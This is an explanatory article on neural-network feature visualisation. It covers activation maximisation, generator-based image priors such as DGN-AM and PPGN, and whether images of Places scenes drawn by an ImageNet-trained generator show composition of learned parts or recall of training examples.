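# Feature visualisation and composition: images of concepts a network never saw, built from known parts

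## What feature visualisation is, and what "never seen" can mean

Feature visualisation is a method for studying a neural network by generating images. A researcher picks one number that the network computes from every image it receives, and a program searches for an image that makes this number as large as possible. The resulting image is a clue to what that part of the network responds to. The neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel worked in a similar way in the 1950s. They showed a cat various pictures while recording from a single cell in its visual cortex, and found that a bar of light in certain positions and orientations made the cell fire. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, begins with that experiment.

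In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), Nguyen, Clune and colleagues used feature visualisation to get an image-making network to draw ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas, although it had been trained only on ImageNet, a collection consisting mostly of photographs of objects. A second network, trained on a collection of scene photographs called Places, steered the drawing. The image-making network may have assembled a picnic area from grass, trees and tables that it had learned to draw separately, or ImageNet may have contained photographs so close to a picnic area that no assembly was necessary. To choose between these explanations, we need to be clear about what the search does and, especially, what "never seen" means.

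### The search

The steering network in such experiments is a classifier, a network trained to assign an image to one of a fixed list of labelled categories. The version of ImageNet used here has 1,000 categories, and the version of Places has 205. Each layer of a classifier computes many numbers from those in the layer before. Each of these numbers is a unit (the literature often says "neuron"), and its value for a given image is its activation. The last layer has one output unit per category, whose activation is the score for that category.

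One could find out what a unit responds to by running many photographs through the network and keeping those that activate it most, but each photograph also contains whatever else was in front of the camera. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a lawn mower on grass. If the photograph strongly activates a unit, the grass may or may not have contributed. If an image built from scratch to activate the "lawn mower" unit also contains grass, it is more likely that grass contributes to the unit's activation.

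Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, stated the building of such an image as an optimisation problem and named it activation maximisation. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. The image wanted is

x* = argmax a(x),

that is, the x for which a(x) is largest. Trying every image is out of the question, since a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, a common input size in this work, is a list of more than 150,000 numbers. The program therefore starts from a random image and climbs by small steps:

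xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ.

The last factor, the gradient, has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. The network's weights stay fixed while each step moves all the colour values at once in the direction that raises the activation, and ε sets how far. Training a network uses the same calculus to adjust the weights instead of the images.

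Such a climb may end on a local peak instead of the highest one. Erhan and colleagues worked with small images (handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs) and found that most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also rescaled the image after every step to the average magnitude of their training examples, so that the search could not raise the activation just by increasing contrast. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the technique to the category outputs of an ImageNet classifier. They maximised a category's raw score instead of the probability derived from it, because a search can also raise that probability by lowering the other categories' scores. The formula has changed little since, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the plain version with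 the same update step.

### Why the bare search yields static

The procedure usually fails to produce a recognisable image when applied to a large classifier without further restrictions. The 2019 survey shows this with the "bell pepper" output unit of CaffeNet, a standard ImageNet classifier. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient until the unit is highly active. The classifier then labels the image "bell pepper", but to a person it looks like coloured static.

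*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already shown how easily this happens. Instead of following a gradient, its method was mostly to alter images at random and keep whichever scored higher. When the program altered individual pixels, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet categories was 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though 45 categories reached 99% or more. When it altered a formula that generates regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, close to the level for real photographs, yet people would not have recognised these images without the category names.

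Their explanation is that a search for a high score needs only features that set a category apart from the other 999, and can leave out its other typical features. The image for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. *Feature Visualization* (2017) adds a mechanical cause. Many classifiers contain layers that move across the image several pixels at a time, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient that the search then copies into the image. The article describes this as an important part of the explanation, with the rest not fully understood. It cannot be the whole cause, since the bred images reached high scores without a gradient. A high score on its own is therefore no evidence that the image contains the object, or even recognisable parts of it.

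### Image priors, generators and codes

The remedy is an image prior, meaning anything that keeps the search close to natural-looking images. In its simplest form it is a penalty R(x) that grows as the image becomes less natural, so that the program looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)].

R may penalise extreme pixel values, as in Simonyan and colleagues' work, or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) report in *Inceptionism* that generating a "banana" from noise does not work very well by itself, but does work once neighbouring pixels have to be correlated. These penalties improve an image's texture but do not organise the image as a whole. According to the survey, a search for a bell pepper with such a penalty may return several pieces of pepper scattered over the picture.

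Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the penalty on pixels with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, the code, into an image. To train it, one passes an ImageNet photograph through an ImageNet classifier, takes the 4,096 numbers that appear at one of the later layers, and adjusts the generator until it can rebuild something close to the photograph from those numbers. The search then leaves pixels alone and changes only the code h:

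h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)],

where G(h) is the image that the generator G draws from h. The gradient runs backwards from the chosen unit through the classifier, through the image and through the generator to the code, while both networks stay fixed. Every candidate image is now something the generator can draw. The method goes by the name DGN-AM. Its successor PPGN, from *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, adds a learned model of which codes are plausible. Neither method requires that the classifier which supplies a(x) be the one that helped to train the generator, and this is how a Places classifier came to steer an ImageNet generator.

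*Feature Visualization* warns that with a learned prior it may be unclear which features come from the network under study and which from the prior. The grass under the lawn mower, for example, may come from the prior, because a generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers may add grass even if the network under study doesn't call for it.

Newer priors have not removed the difficulty. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a conflict in which strong activation pulls the image towards noise and a strong prior pulls it towards generic pictures that ignore the unit. They propose drawing images with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(β · s(x)), where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets the balance. The logarithm of this probability is log p(x) + β · s(x) plus a constant,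 so, like the sums above, it has one term for naturalness and one for the unit. For p(x) they use a diffusion model, a generator that makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the search to the diffusion model itself, climbing towards codes that activate features inside it.

### Three senses of "never seen"

Nguyen and colleagues count the picnic area among the image types that the generator "never saw during training", which is correct in the sense that its training set contained no Places photographs. The Places classifier, however, learned from 2.5 million labelled photographs of scenes, including picnic areas. Leaving out the Places photographs also doesn't guarantee that the generator never saw their subjects. ImageNet has a "prison" category, which Nguyen and colleagues used in another experiment, so the jail cell is a weaker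 example of novelty than the picnic area.

A different claim is that a network learned a concept without being given a label for it. A scene classifier receives the label "picnic area" for a whole photograph and no label for the tree or the table in it. If a unit inside that classifier responds to trees, the accurate description is "never labelled" rather than "never seen", because the trees were in the photographs. Mordvintsev and colleagues found the same thing in an object classifier. Their images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached to each, and they suggested that the network may never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

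ImageNet's unlabelled content is fairly well documented. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a classification task in which each image has exactly one ground-truth label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the validation set, the part reserved for checking trained networks, and marked every object from the 1,000 categories that stands out at first viewing. They found that 33.3% of the images show more than one category and 3.8% show none. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and a window shade. They note that the label usually reflects the search query that retrieved the picture. These figures cover only the validation set, and they must understate the unlabelled content, because grass and trees are not ImageNet categories and so are not counted.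 Grass appears behind many of the dogs and lawn mowers, so a generator that learns to rebuild these photographs also learns to draw grass, even though no image is labelled "grass".

In the strictest sense, "never seen" means that a combination was absent from all the training data of both networks. The picnic area doesn't qualify, because the classifier was trained on whole picnic areas. A better candidate is the image of a brambling, a small finch, sitting on a dining table, which Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues obtained by driving two output units at once. But the method does not rule out that one of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs shows a bird on a table. Experimenters can be more certain of absence with a held-out concept, which is a category, combination or style they deliberately keep out of the training data.

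### Combining parts or recalling an example

Even if the absence is certain, we still need to say what would count as combining parts. In a small invented example, an image is a list of three entries (grass, tree, house), each 1 if the part is present and 0 if not. A classifier has a category "yard", and its training data contain two yards, one with grass and a tree, (1,1,0), and one with grass and a house, (1,0,1). Its "yard" unit might work in either of two ways. An adding unit counts the parts present. A nearest-example unit stores both training yards and scores an image as 3 minus the number of entries in which it differs from the closer one.

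| Image | In training? | Adding unit | Nearest-example unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) grass, tree | yes | 2 | 3 |
| (1,0,1) grass, house | yes | 2 | 3 |
| (1,1,1) grass, tree, house | no | 3 | 2 |
| (1,0,0) grass only | no | 1 | 2 |

Both units respond to the two training yards in the same way, so performance on the training data cannot show which unit the classifier contains. Feature visualisation can distinguish them. A search on the adding unit ends at (1,1,1), a yard that no training image shows. A search on the nearest-example unit ends at one of the stored yards, and which one depends on the starting point.

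Composition means producing or recognising a whole from known parts in a combination not seen in training. If a network does this, the score should keep rising as fitting parts are added, past anything in the training set. A memorised exemplar is a training image, or a near copy of one, that a network can reproduce. If the network relies on one, the best image should match a training image or lie very close to it, and the score should drop as the image moves away, even when the change adds a part that belongs in a yard. Testing for memorisation with real photographs requires some way to decide when two images are close, and tests for copying differ mainly in that choice.

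Psychologists have argued for decades over a related question about people. According to Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, prototype models assume that people store one ideal member per category, often an average, while exemplar models assume that they store the individual examples. People tend to prefer a prototype they have not been shown. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* notes that calculations on stored examples alone can produce this preference, even though it looks like evidence against exemplar models.

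The invented yards show how if we add a third training yard with a tree and a house on bare ground, (0,1,1), and let the unit sum its closeness to all three stored yards instead of taking the nearest. The full yard (1,1,1), still absent from training, now scores 6, and each stored yard scores 5. This unit's score equals the adding unit's score plus 3 for every possible image, so no search or test image could distinguish the two. A peak at a new combination is therefore evidence about what a network does with parts, but not about whether it keeps examples in some form. This is a good reason to define composition by its predictions and leave open what the network stores.

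The adding unit has another limitation, which carries over to real images. Its three entries record that grass, a tree and a house are present, but not where they are. A house behind a tree on a lawn scores 3, and so does an upside-down house with the tree on top and the grass in the sky. A search can therefore reach a new combination without any information about arrangement. If the search runs through a generator, the picture may still be properly arranged, because the generator learned from photographs in which the grass is at the bottom.

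## Scenes drawn by a generator trained on another dataset

A generator can supply an arrangement of parts that a search for parts would lack, but only if it has learned one from its training photographs. The scene experiments of 2016 tested how far this learning extends by having a generator trained on ImageNet draw categories from Places. To judge the results, we need to know how the generator learned to draw and how much of the new subject matter ImageNet already contained.

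### How DGN-AM draws an image

DGN-AM starts from CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. In its last three layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Layer fc8 produces the 1,000 category scores. The code is the 4,096 numbers produced by fc6, which form a compressed description of the whole photograph.

Nguyen and colleagues took their generator from Dosovitskiy and Brox, who had trained it to rebuild photographs from these codes. Since 4,096 numbers cannot hold every detail of a photograph, an exact copy is out of reach, and the training has to define what counts as close. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, trained a generator by much the same recipe and wrote out the quantity that the training makes as small as possible:

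L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖² − log D(x̂),

where x is the photograph and x̂ the reconstruction. The first term compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second compares what the classifier computes from them at its fifth layer, written f, so a patch of grass can differ in its individual blades at little cost as long as it still registers as grass. In the last term, D(x̂) is the probability, as estimated by another network, that x̂ is a real photograph. This other network, the discriminator, trains alongside the generator and learns to tell photographs from reconstructions. When the researchers left its term out, the images became blurrier.

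The generator never receives a category label, but ImageNet's labels influenced it indirectly, because the numbers it takes as input are codes that CaffeNet learned to compute in order to tell 1,000 labelled categories apart. Five referees reviewed the DGN-AM paper by Nguyen and colleagues for NIPS 2016. The most enthusiastic had one complaint, that the paper gave this construction too little attention, although many of its results depend on the relation between the generator and the network that supplied the codes.

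In the search for a code, the penalty R(h) is proportional to the code's length, so that the goal becomes

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖], with λ = 0.005,

where ‖h‖, the length of the code, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The penalty is mild. A code whose 4,096 entries all equal 1 has length 64 and loses only 0.32 from its activation.

Another restriction, clipping, probably has a larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation photographs through CaffeNet and measured the standard deviation, σ, of each of the 4,096 numbers. During the search, each number has to stay between 0 and 3σ. The lower limit is 0 because CaffeNet replaces negative values at this layer with 0. Without an upper limit, the search could push a number far beyond what any photograph produces, and the generator was not trained on such codes.

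Clipping improved the images substantially, though Nguyen and colleagues called it a primitive prior. It limits each number separately, so it allows combinations of values that never occur together in a photograph. One referee also found it heuristic and asked why the team had not used a related type of generator that comes with a prior over its codes. Allowing such combinations may have helped in drawing unfamiliar scenes, because a scene absent from ImageNet may need values that no ImageNet photograph produces together.

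### Why the code comes from fc6

Dosovitskiy and Brox had published several generators, each trained to invert a different layer of CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues compared four of them, two for convolutional layers (the third and fifth) and two for fc6 and fc7. With convolutional codes, the search typically filled the image with repeated fragments. Codes from fc6 and fc7 gave images with a much more coherent overall structure, and the researchers thought those from fc6 looked best.

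Generators for fc6 work better for feature visualisation than generators for early layers, even though the latter rebuild photographs far more accurately. When a generator rebuilds a photograph, all the numbers in the code come from that photograph, so they fit together. In feature visualisation, the search has to find the numbers. Each number in a convolutional code concerns a small patch of the image, and the search adjusts it without information about the rest. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of whether the picture should show one robin or four. A search over patches can raise the "robin" score by making each patch more like part of a robin, but no number in the code determines how many birds there are. Each number at fc6 depends on the entire image, so codes at this layer can represent how many objects there are, how large they are and where they are, and the generator can make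 all the pixels fit that layout.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that a convolutional code may be harder to search because it is longer. *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2014) describes a network of the same design, in which the output after the fifth layer is a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers at each position. The total is 9,216 numbers, more than twice as many as at fc6. The two explanations are compatible, and Nguyen and colleagues ran no experiment to separate them.

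If the first explanation is right, it matters a good deal for scenes. A picnic area needs trees that rise from the ground and a table that stands on the grass. With an fc6 code, the search does not have to build this layout pixel by pixel, because the generator has learned from whole photographs which layouts go with which codes. The search uses the classifier's score to select among the layouts the generator can draw, so it cannot find a layout that has no code.

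### Steering with a scene classifier

For the scene test, Nguyen and colleagues kept the same generator and replaced only the classifier that supplies the activation a(x). The new classifier, an AlexNet trained on the Places photographs, has almost the same design as CaffeNet. It chooses among 205 scene categories and is right 50.1% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues, who built Places, trained a network like this one that classified 50.0% of the test photographs correctly, whereas random guessing would succeed less than 0.5% of the time. Many of the errors are probably near misses, because the correct category was among the network's five best guesses for 81.1% of the photographs. The categories include "bedroom", "hotel room" and "dorm room", which a person could easily confuse as well.

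Nguyen and colleagues concluded from these images that the ImageNet prior generalises well to Places, at least when the classifier steering the generator has the same architecture as the network that supplied the codes. In the later PPGN paper, they named ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas as scenes that DGN-AM had produced this way.

Both papers label the scenes only with their category names and don't point out parts such as trees and tables. Two related experiments were published with descriptions of the parts. In one of them, researchers extended DGN-AM so that the image had to match a map assigning a kind of object to each region. A picture from this work, reproduced in a 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, shows a building on green grass under a blue sky. The generator could evidently draw all three in one picture, but the map had fixed their positions, so the search did not have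 to find the arrangement.

The other set of images is for "volcano", a category in both ImageNet and Places. Steered by an ImageNet classifier, PPGN drew dormant volcanoes and fiery orange ones, with one or two peaks. The ground below the peaks was scree, green forest or glacier, and the sky ranged from midday blue through sunset colours to black. Peak, ground and sky vary from picture to picture much as interchangeable parts would. However, each of these combinations could have come from a single photograph in ImageNet's volcano category.

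Nguyen and colleagues also used the ImageNet generator to visualise units inside the scene classifier. They found units in the classifier's fifth layer that respond to water towers and to fountains. Both are also ImageNet categories, so the generator had been trained on images of them.

### PPGN's probabilistic account

DGN-AM tends to return much the same picture for a category however often one runs it. PPGN was an attempt to get more variety and better quality, and it came with an account of the search in terms of probability. Nguyen and colleagues start from the joint probability of an image x and a category y and split it in two:

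p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x).

Here p(x) is the probability of the image x regardless of category, and p(y|x) is the probability the classifier assigns to category y given x. To draw a picnic area, one sets y to that category and searches for images that make the product p(x)p(y|x) large. The product is small for coloured static that the classifier labels a picnic area, because p(x) is tiny, and for an ordinary photograph of a dog, because p(y|x) is close to zero.

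Instead of looking for the single best image, PPGN aims to draw varied samples, with likelier images turning up more often. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each factor contributes its own term to the update:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|xₜ)/∂xₜ + N(0, ε₃²).

The ε₁ term moves the image towards images in general, whatever their category. The ε₂ term moves it towards higher confidence in the chosen category. The last term is random noise with standard deviation ε₃, which keeps the search from settling on one picture. Older methods are special cases. Setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0) gives the bare search that ends in static. DGN-AM uses (λ, 1, 0), searches over codes instead of pixels, and assumes that the codes follow a bell curve around zero.

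The ε₂ term also differs slightly from DGN-AM's target. DGN-AM raises the raw score of one output unit, and the scores of similar categories may rise along with it. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two antelopes: an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly as well. Among scenes, the same could happen with "hotel room" and "bedroom". PPGN uses the logarithm of the probability,

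log p(y|x) = a_y(x) − log Σⱼ exp(aⱼ(x)),

where a_y is the score of the chosen category and the sum runs over all categories. The second part grows when any score is high, so the search gains little from features that hotel rooms share with bedrooms and more from those that set them apart. Earlier researchers had obtained poor images when they maximised the probability itself. The survey suggests that this was because its gradient contains the probability as a factor, which makes the steps tiny while the probability is still near zero. The logarithm removes that factor.

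In practice, PPGN works on codes as well, and for the ε₁ term it needs a model of which codes are plausible. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore an input after the addition of noise, can provide one. If R(h) is the restored version of the code h, the difference R(h) − h points towards more plausible codes, and for small amounts of noise it is approximately proportional to the gradient of log p(h). The update becomes

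hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁ · (R(hₜ) − hₜ) + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|G(hₜ))/∂hₜ + N(0, ε₃²).

In the version that gave the best images, R consists of the generator and the ImageNet classifier. The generator draws an image from the code h, and the classifier computes a new code, R(h), from that image. If the two codes differ, the update moves h slightly towards the new one. Nguyen and colleagues chose ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷ by trial. Because ε₃ makes the noise almost zero, the method is in practice closer to plain gradient ascent than the sampling theory suggests. When ε₁ was too large, the images became generic and no longer showed the chosen category.

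With the Places classifier in the ε₂ term, PPGN generated images of scenes such as alleys and hotel rooms. Nguyen and colleagues describe the images as realistic-looking and note that this worked despite a strong prior learned from ImageNet.

The factorisation helps explain what such a success would require if the scenes were really new. The prior p(x) would have to be above zero for those scenes, because otherwise the product is zero whatever the classifier outputs. In the invented example, the two training yards are (1,1,0), with grass and a tree, and (1,0,1), with grass and a house. A prior that only counts training images gives each of them probability 1/2 and gives the full yard (1,1,1) probability 0. A prior that multiplies the frequencies of the parts, which are 1 for grass and 1/2 each for the tree and the house, gives the full yard 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A "yard" classifier can therefore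 pull the search to this combination, which neither training image shows, with the multiplying prior but not with the counting prior.

A generator that draws an entirely new scene must therefore allow for images beyond its training set, but it does not have to do so by multiplying parts. If ImageNet already contains picnic areas, however, even the counting prior would be enough.

### How new the scenes were to the generator

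The Places classifier had been trained on at least 5,000 photographs of every scene category, so a scene could be new only to the generator. Whether it was new depends first on how the two datasets' lists of categories compare.

When Zhou and colleagues trained a single network on both ImageNet and Places, they removed the ImageNet categories that duplicated a Places scene. This left 1,183 of the combined 1,205 categories, which implies 22 duplicates. Comparing the Places names with the class list in Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* gives nearly the same result. ImageNet has a category of the same or almost the same name for 23 of the scenes, including castle, dam, fountain, palace, viaduct, volcano, water tower, bakery and shoe shop. "Jail cell" and "prison" make a 24th pair. About one in nine of the 205 Places categories was therefore also in the generator's training data. Zhou and colleagues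 also give a figure of 128 of 205, but it evidently refers to the full ImageNet database, from which the 1,000 categories were selected.

Of the five scenes that the PPGN paper names, only the jail cell has a counterpart in the generator's training data, "prison". A photograph of a prison could show the building from outside, and a generator would learn little about cells from it. But when Nguyen and colleagues activated the "prison" and "candles" units together, they obtained a prison seen from outside at night, and they listed this among the images that revealed a new side of a unit. The image for "prison" alone therefore probably showed something else, and an interior with bars seems most likely.

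ImageNet has no category for ballrooms, picnic areas, alleys or hotel rooms, but it has related ones. For picnic areas it has "patio" and "dining table", and photographs of patios probably often show a table outdoors among plants. For hotel rooms it has "four-poster", "table lamp" and "window shade". A generator that composes would draw on these categories, but one would also expect them to include photographs that already show most of a picnic area or a hotel room. Nobody has reported searching ImageNet for such photographs.

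Places and ImageNet may contain different kinds of photograph under the same category name. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 88 scene categories that Places shares with the full ImageNet database. A simple classifier recognised 54.2% of Places test photographs when trained on Places, and 44.6% when trained on ImageNet. A generator trained on ImageNet's castles has therefore learned much, but not all, of what castles look like in Places.

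Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the codes of an ImageNet classifier distinguish scenes. They used a network of CaffeNet's design and took the numbers from its last layer before the category scores, which they say differ little from those at fc6. They trained a linear classifier, which only forms weighted sums, to recognise all 205 Places categories from these numbers. It reached 40.8% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for the network trained on Places from the start. The ImageNet network had no category for ballrooms or alleys, yet its numbers differ enough between kinds of scene for weighted sums to identify many of them.

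This fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation for their success, that the fc6 features are fairly general and cover natural images as a whole. It also makes the scene images less surprising, since a code could already describe a scene in terms learned mostly from objects. The images further show that the generator could draw from such codes, although it was trained only on codes of ImageNet photographs.

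### Settings chosen by eye, and no score for the scenes

How well the generator drew the scenes is a matter of judgement. For DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of penalty weight, number of steps and step size, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. This is a reasonable way to get pictures that people can interpret, but it makes the pictures weaker evidence about the networks, because anyone who tries many settings and keeps the most convincing results will have some to show. For classifiers trained on cut-up or blurred photographs, the generator drew cut-up or blurred objects, so it does not make everything look natural, but this doesn't show how often the scenes succeeded. The paper includes 120 randomly chosen images for the ImageNet categories, which let readers judge the typical quality. It has no such sample for Places, and no count of how many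 of the 205 Places categories came out recognisable.

The activations cannot replace such a count, because Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activates a unit and how recognisable it is. One of their referees considered this a problem for the whole approach, and asked why a more recognisable image should improve our understanding of the unit if recognisability has nothing to do with activation. The referee also cited research on a grasshopper's auditory neuron, which responds most strongly to sounds that are nothing like those in the animal's natural surroundings. The objection also applies to the scenes, since a high "ballroom" score and people seeing a ballroom in the picture are separate findings.

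Nguyen and colleagues report a more objective measure for ImageNet categories. Inception, a classifier not used in the search, recognised the intended category in 59.6% of PPGN's images and in 76.1% of real photographs. The paper gives no such score for the scenes, though the test would have required only a second scene classifier, preferably of a different design. An image that exploits a quirk of the classifier steering the search is less likely to score highly with an independent one. Using a classifier also avoids the bias of a researcher who hopes to see a picnic area in a picture labelled "picnic area".

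Another referee could not tell to what extent DGN-AM merely retrieves training images and small variations of them. Nguyen and colleagues compared their images with the closest training photographs, but only within each ImageNet category. They could not have done this for a picnic area, because the generator's training set has no category of that name.

### Human actions and other architectures

The same generator did less well with other classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues used it with a network that recognises human actions in videos and processes each frame separately. The network was trained on UCF-101, which contains 13,320 videos in 101 classes of action. Nguyen and colleagues describe the images as decent, but not as sharp and clear as the scenes. The subject matter may be one reason, because ImageNet mostly shows objects and UCF-101 shows people doing things. Another may be that the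 action network is a heavily modified version of CaffeNet. The experiment changed both at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

Two further tests changed only the network's design. GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, and a ResNet with 50 are both ImageNet classifiers, so the generator's training data covered all their categories. Both are also accurate, with the correct category among their top five predictions for 88.9% and 93.3% of photographs, respectively. The images were still worse than those for CaffeNet, and quality tended to fall as the design became less similar to CaffeNet's. Nguyen and colleagues add that the depth of these networks may be responsible, because the gradient has to pass back through more layers.

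The generator produced good images of mostly unfamiliar scenes when the steering classifier's design matched that of the network that supplied the codes, but poorer images of familiar categories when the design was unfamiliar. This suggests that the match matters at least as much as the generator's experience with the subject. The Places result comes from a scene classifier built almost exactly like CaffeNet, so we do not know whether a scene classifier of another design would have produced recognisable picnic areas.

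The referees of Nguyen and colleagues' paper noticed these limits. One objected that getting the best results on each new architecture would require training a new generator. Another judged the pictures more harshly than the researchers had, and saw signs of lower quality on Places as well as on GoogLeNet. This disagreement can't be settled because the scenes were not scored.

DGN-AM does not draw the faces of people and animals well, even with CaffeNet as the steering network. When Nguyen and colleagues steered PPGN with captions instead of categories, it failed on "people" and "giraffe", neither of which is an ImageNet category. Badly drawn faces would spoil many pictures of human actions but few pictures of alleys or hotel rooms, which consist largely of surfaces, furniture and plants.

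One would expect this pattern from a generator that builds pictures out of familiar parts, but also from one that only adapts the nearest training photograph. The first kind could draw on plenty of grass, trees and tables in ImageNet for a picnic area, but would find hardly anything that could serve as a giraffe's neck. The second kind would fail in the same places because ImageNet is far more likely to contain something close to a picnic area than something close to a giraffe.

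## Whether the image shows the classifier's knowledge or the generator's

If a search for "yard" returns a well-arranged picture, the layout may have come from the generator alone, and the classifier may have learned only which parts a yard contains.

An invented calculation shows how this can happen. It rates an image by log p(x) + β · s(x), as in the formula of Zhou, Luo and colleagues. A larger β gives the unit more influence relative to the prior. The table gives values for three pictures and two units. The parts-only unit responds equally to a yard in either orientation, while the inverted unit responds more to an upside-down yard. Both respond most to static, as real units often do.

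| Picture | log p(x) | Parts-only unit | Inverted unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright yard | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Upside-down yard | −6 | 3 | 3 |
| Static | −30 | 10 | 10 |

With β = 1, the upright yard has the highest total for both units, so the search returns the same picture for both. With β = 3, the inverted unit's totals are 1 for the upright yard, 3 for the upside-down yard and 0 for static, so the search returns the upside-down yard. For the parts-only unit, it still returns the upright yard. With β = 5, both searches end in static. A stronger prior gives clearer images but reduces the unit's effect on them.

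Even at β = 3, where the units yield different pictures, the parts-only unit's yard is upright only because of the prior. A single well-arranged picture is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about arrangement. A difference between two pictures is better evidence, as long as the same generator produced both and only the classifier changed.

### Classifiers trained on altered photographs

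Nguyen and colleagues made such a comparison with DGN-AM, the method behind the first scene images. They trained three new classifiers of CaffeNet's design, each with 2,000 categories instead of 1,000. Half of the categories contained ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other half contained altered ones. For the first classifier, they altered the photographs by cutting each into quarters and rearranging the quarters at random. For the second, they changed the order of the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green, which preserves the shapes but makes the colours unnatural. For the third, they blurred the photographs. They then visualised the output units of all three classifiers with the same generator, which had learned only from unaltered photographs.

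The units for ordinary categories often produced whole, sharp objects in realistic colours. The units for altered categories produced cut-up objects, objects in the swapped colours and objects with washed-out details. The generator was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the classifiers. DGN-AM's prior is evidently weak enough that the unit for an inverted category can produce an upside-down yard.

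The shuffled images also show that the generator is not restricted to the layouts of its training photographs. It had learned to rebuild whole objects, yet it could draw them with their quarters in the wrong places.

The test does not settle the question for scenes, because the altered categories forced the classifier to learn layout, which ordinary training may not require. A classifier with separate categories for whole and shuffled bramblings cannot distinguish them by their parts, which are the same. The Places classifier had no category for shuffled ballrooms, so its training did not penalise it for classifying a ballroom with the floor at the top as a ballroom. Its units could therefore respond only to parts, regardless of arrangement. The generator would then determine the layout, and the ballroom would look just as well arranged. The experiment shows that DGN-AM can display what a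 classifier has learned about layout, but not that an ordinary scene classifier has learned anything about it.

Even the shuffled categories may not require much information about what belongs where. Reassembling the quarters leaves two straight seams through the middle of the picture, where lines and surfaces break off. A unit could recognise shuffled photographs by these seams alone.

The blurred categories show that the fine detail in the generator's images depends on the classifier. They don't show whether layout does too, because neither blurring an image nor swapping its colours moves the objects in it. All these categories also came from ImageNet, the generator's training set, whereas most of the scenes had subjects from outside it.

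In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a CaffeNet on unaltered photographs, saved a copy every 10,000 steps and visualised each copy with the usual generator. Early in training, the images for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue sea, but by about 300,000 steps the images showed the garment. The generator was the same at both points, so the change in content came from the classifier. This is evidence that the classifier influences which parts appear in an image, but again not that it influences where they appear.

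The researchers also trained two classifiers, one on 10% of the ImageNet photographs and the other on 25%, until each labelled all its training photographs correctly. On new photographs, they were right 20.2% and 31.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a well-trained CaffeNet. Their images were worse but still recognisable, perhaps because the generator makes up for part of what the classifiers lack.

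### Typical and untypical views

DGN-AM draws some categories badly. A school bus may appear at the edge of the picture, and a dog may be a patch of fur instead of an animal with four legs. Either the generator cannot draw these objects whole, or the classifier's units do not respond specifically to whole objects.

To find out, Nguyen and colleagues chose five such categories: school bus, tabby cat, Irish terrier, hartebeest and cup. For each one, they moved all the typical views, such as a complete bus, into a new category and left the other photographs in the old one. They added modified copies of the images until each of the ten categories had about 1,300, like the rest of ImageNet, and then trained a classifier on all 1,005 categories. With the same generator as before, the images for the typical-view units now showed an entire bus with wheels and windows, a terrier on its feet and a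 tabby seen from the front. The images for the other five units showed much the same fragments as before.

The generator could therefore draw a whole bus, and the earlier failure reflected the photographs the classifier had learned from. Only 2% of the school bus photographs were typical views, compared with 3% for the tabby cat, 4% for the Irish terrier, 6% for the hartebeest and 18% for the cup. The share was mostly higher in categories that DGN-AM had drawn well from the start, which the researchers did not split: 31% for the table lamp, 49% for the brambling, 39% for the beacon and 29% for the lipstick. But the joystick had 19%, almost the same as the cup, so the share of typical views cannot be the only factor.

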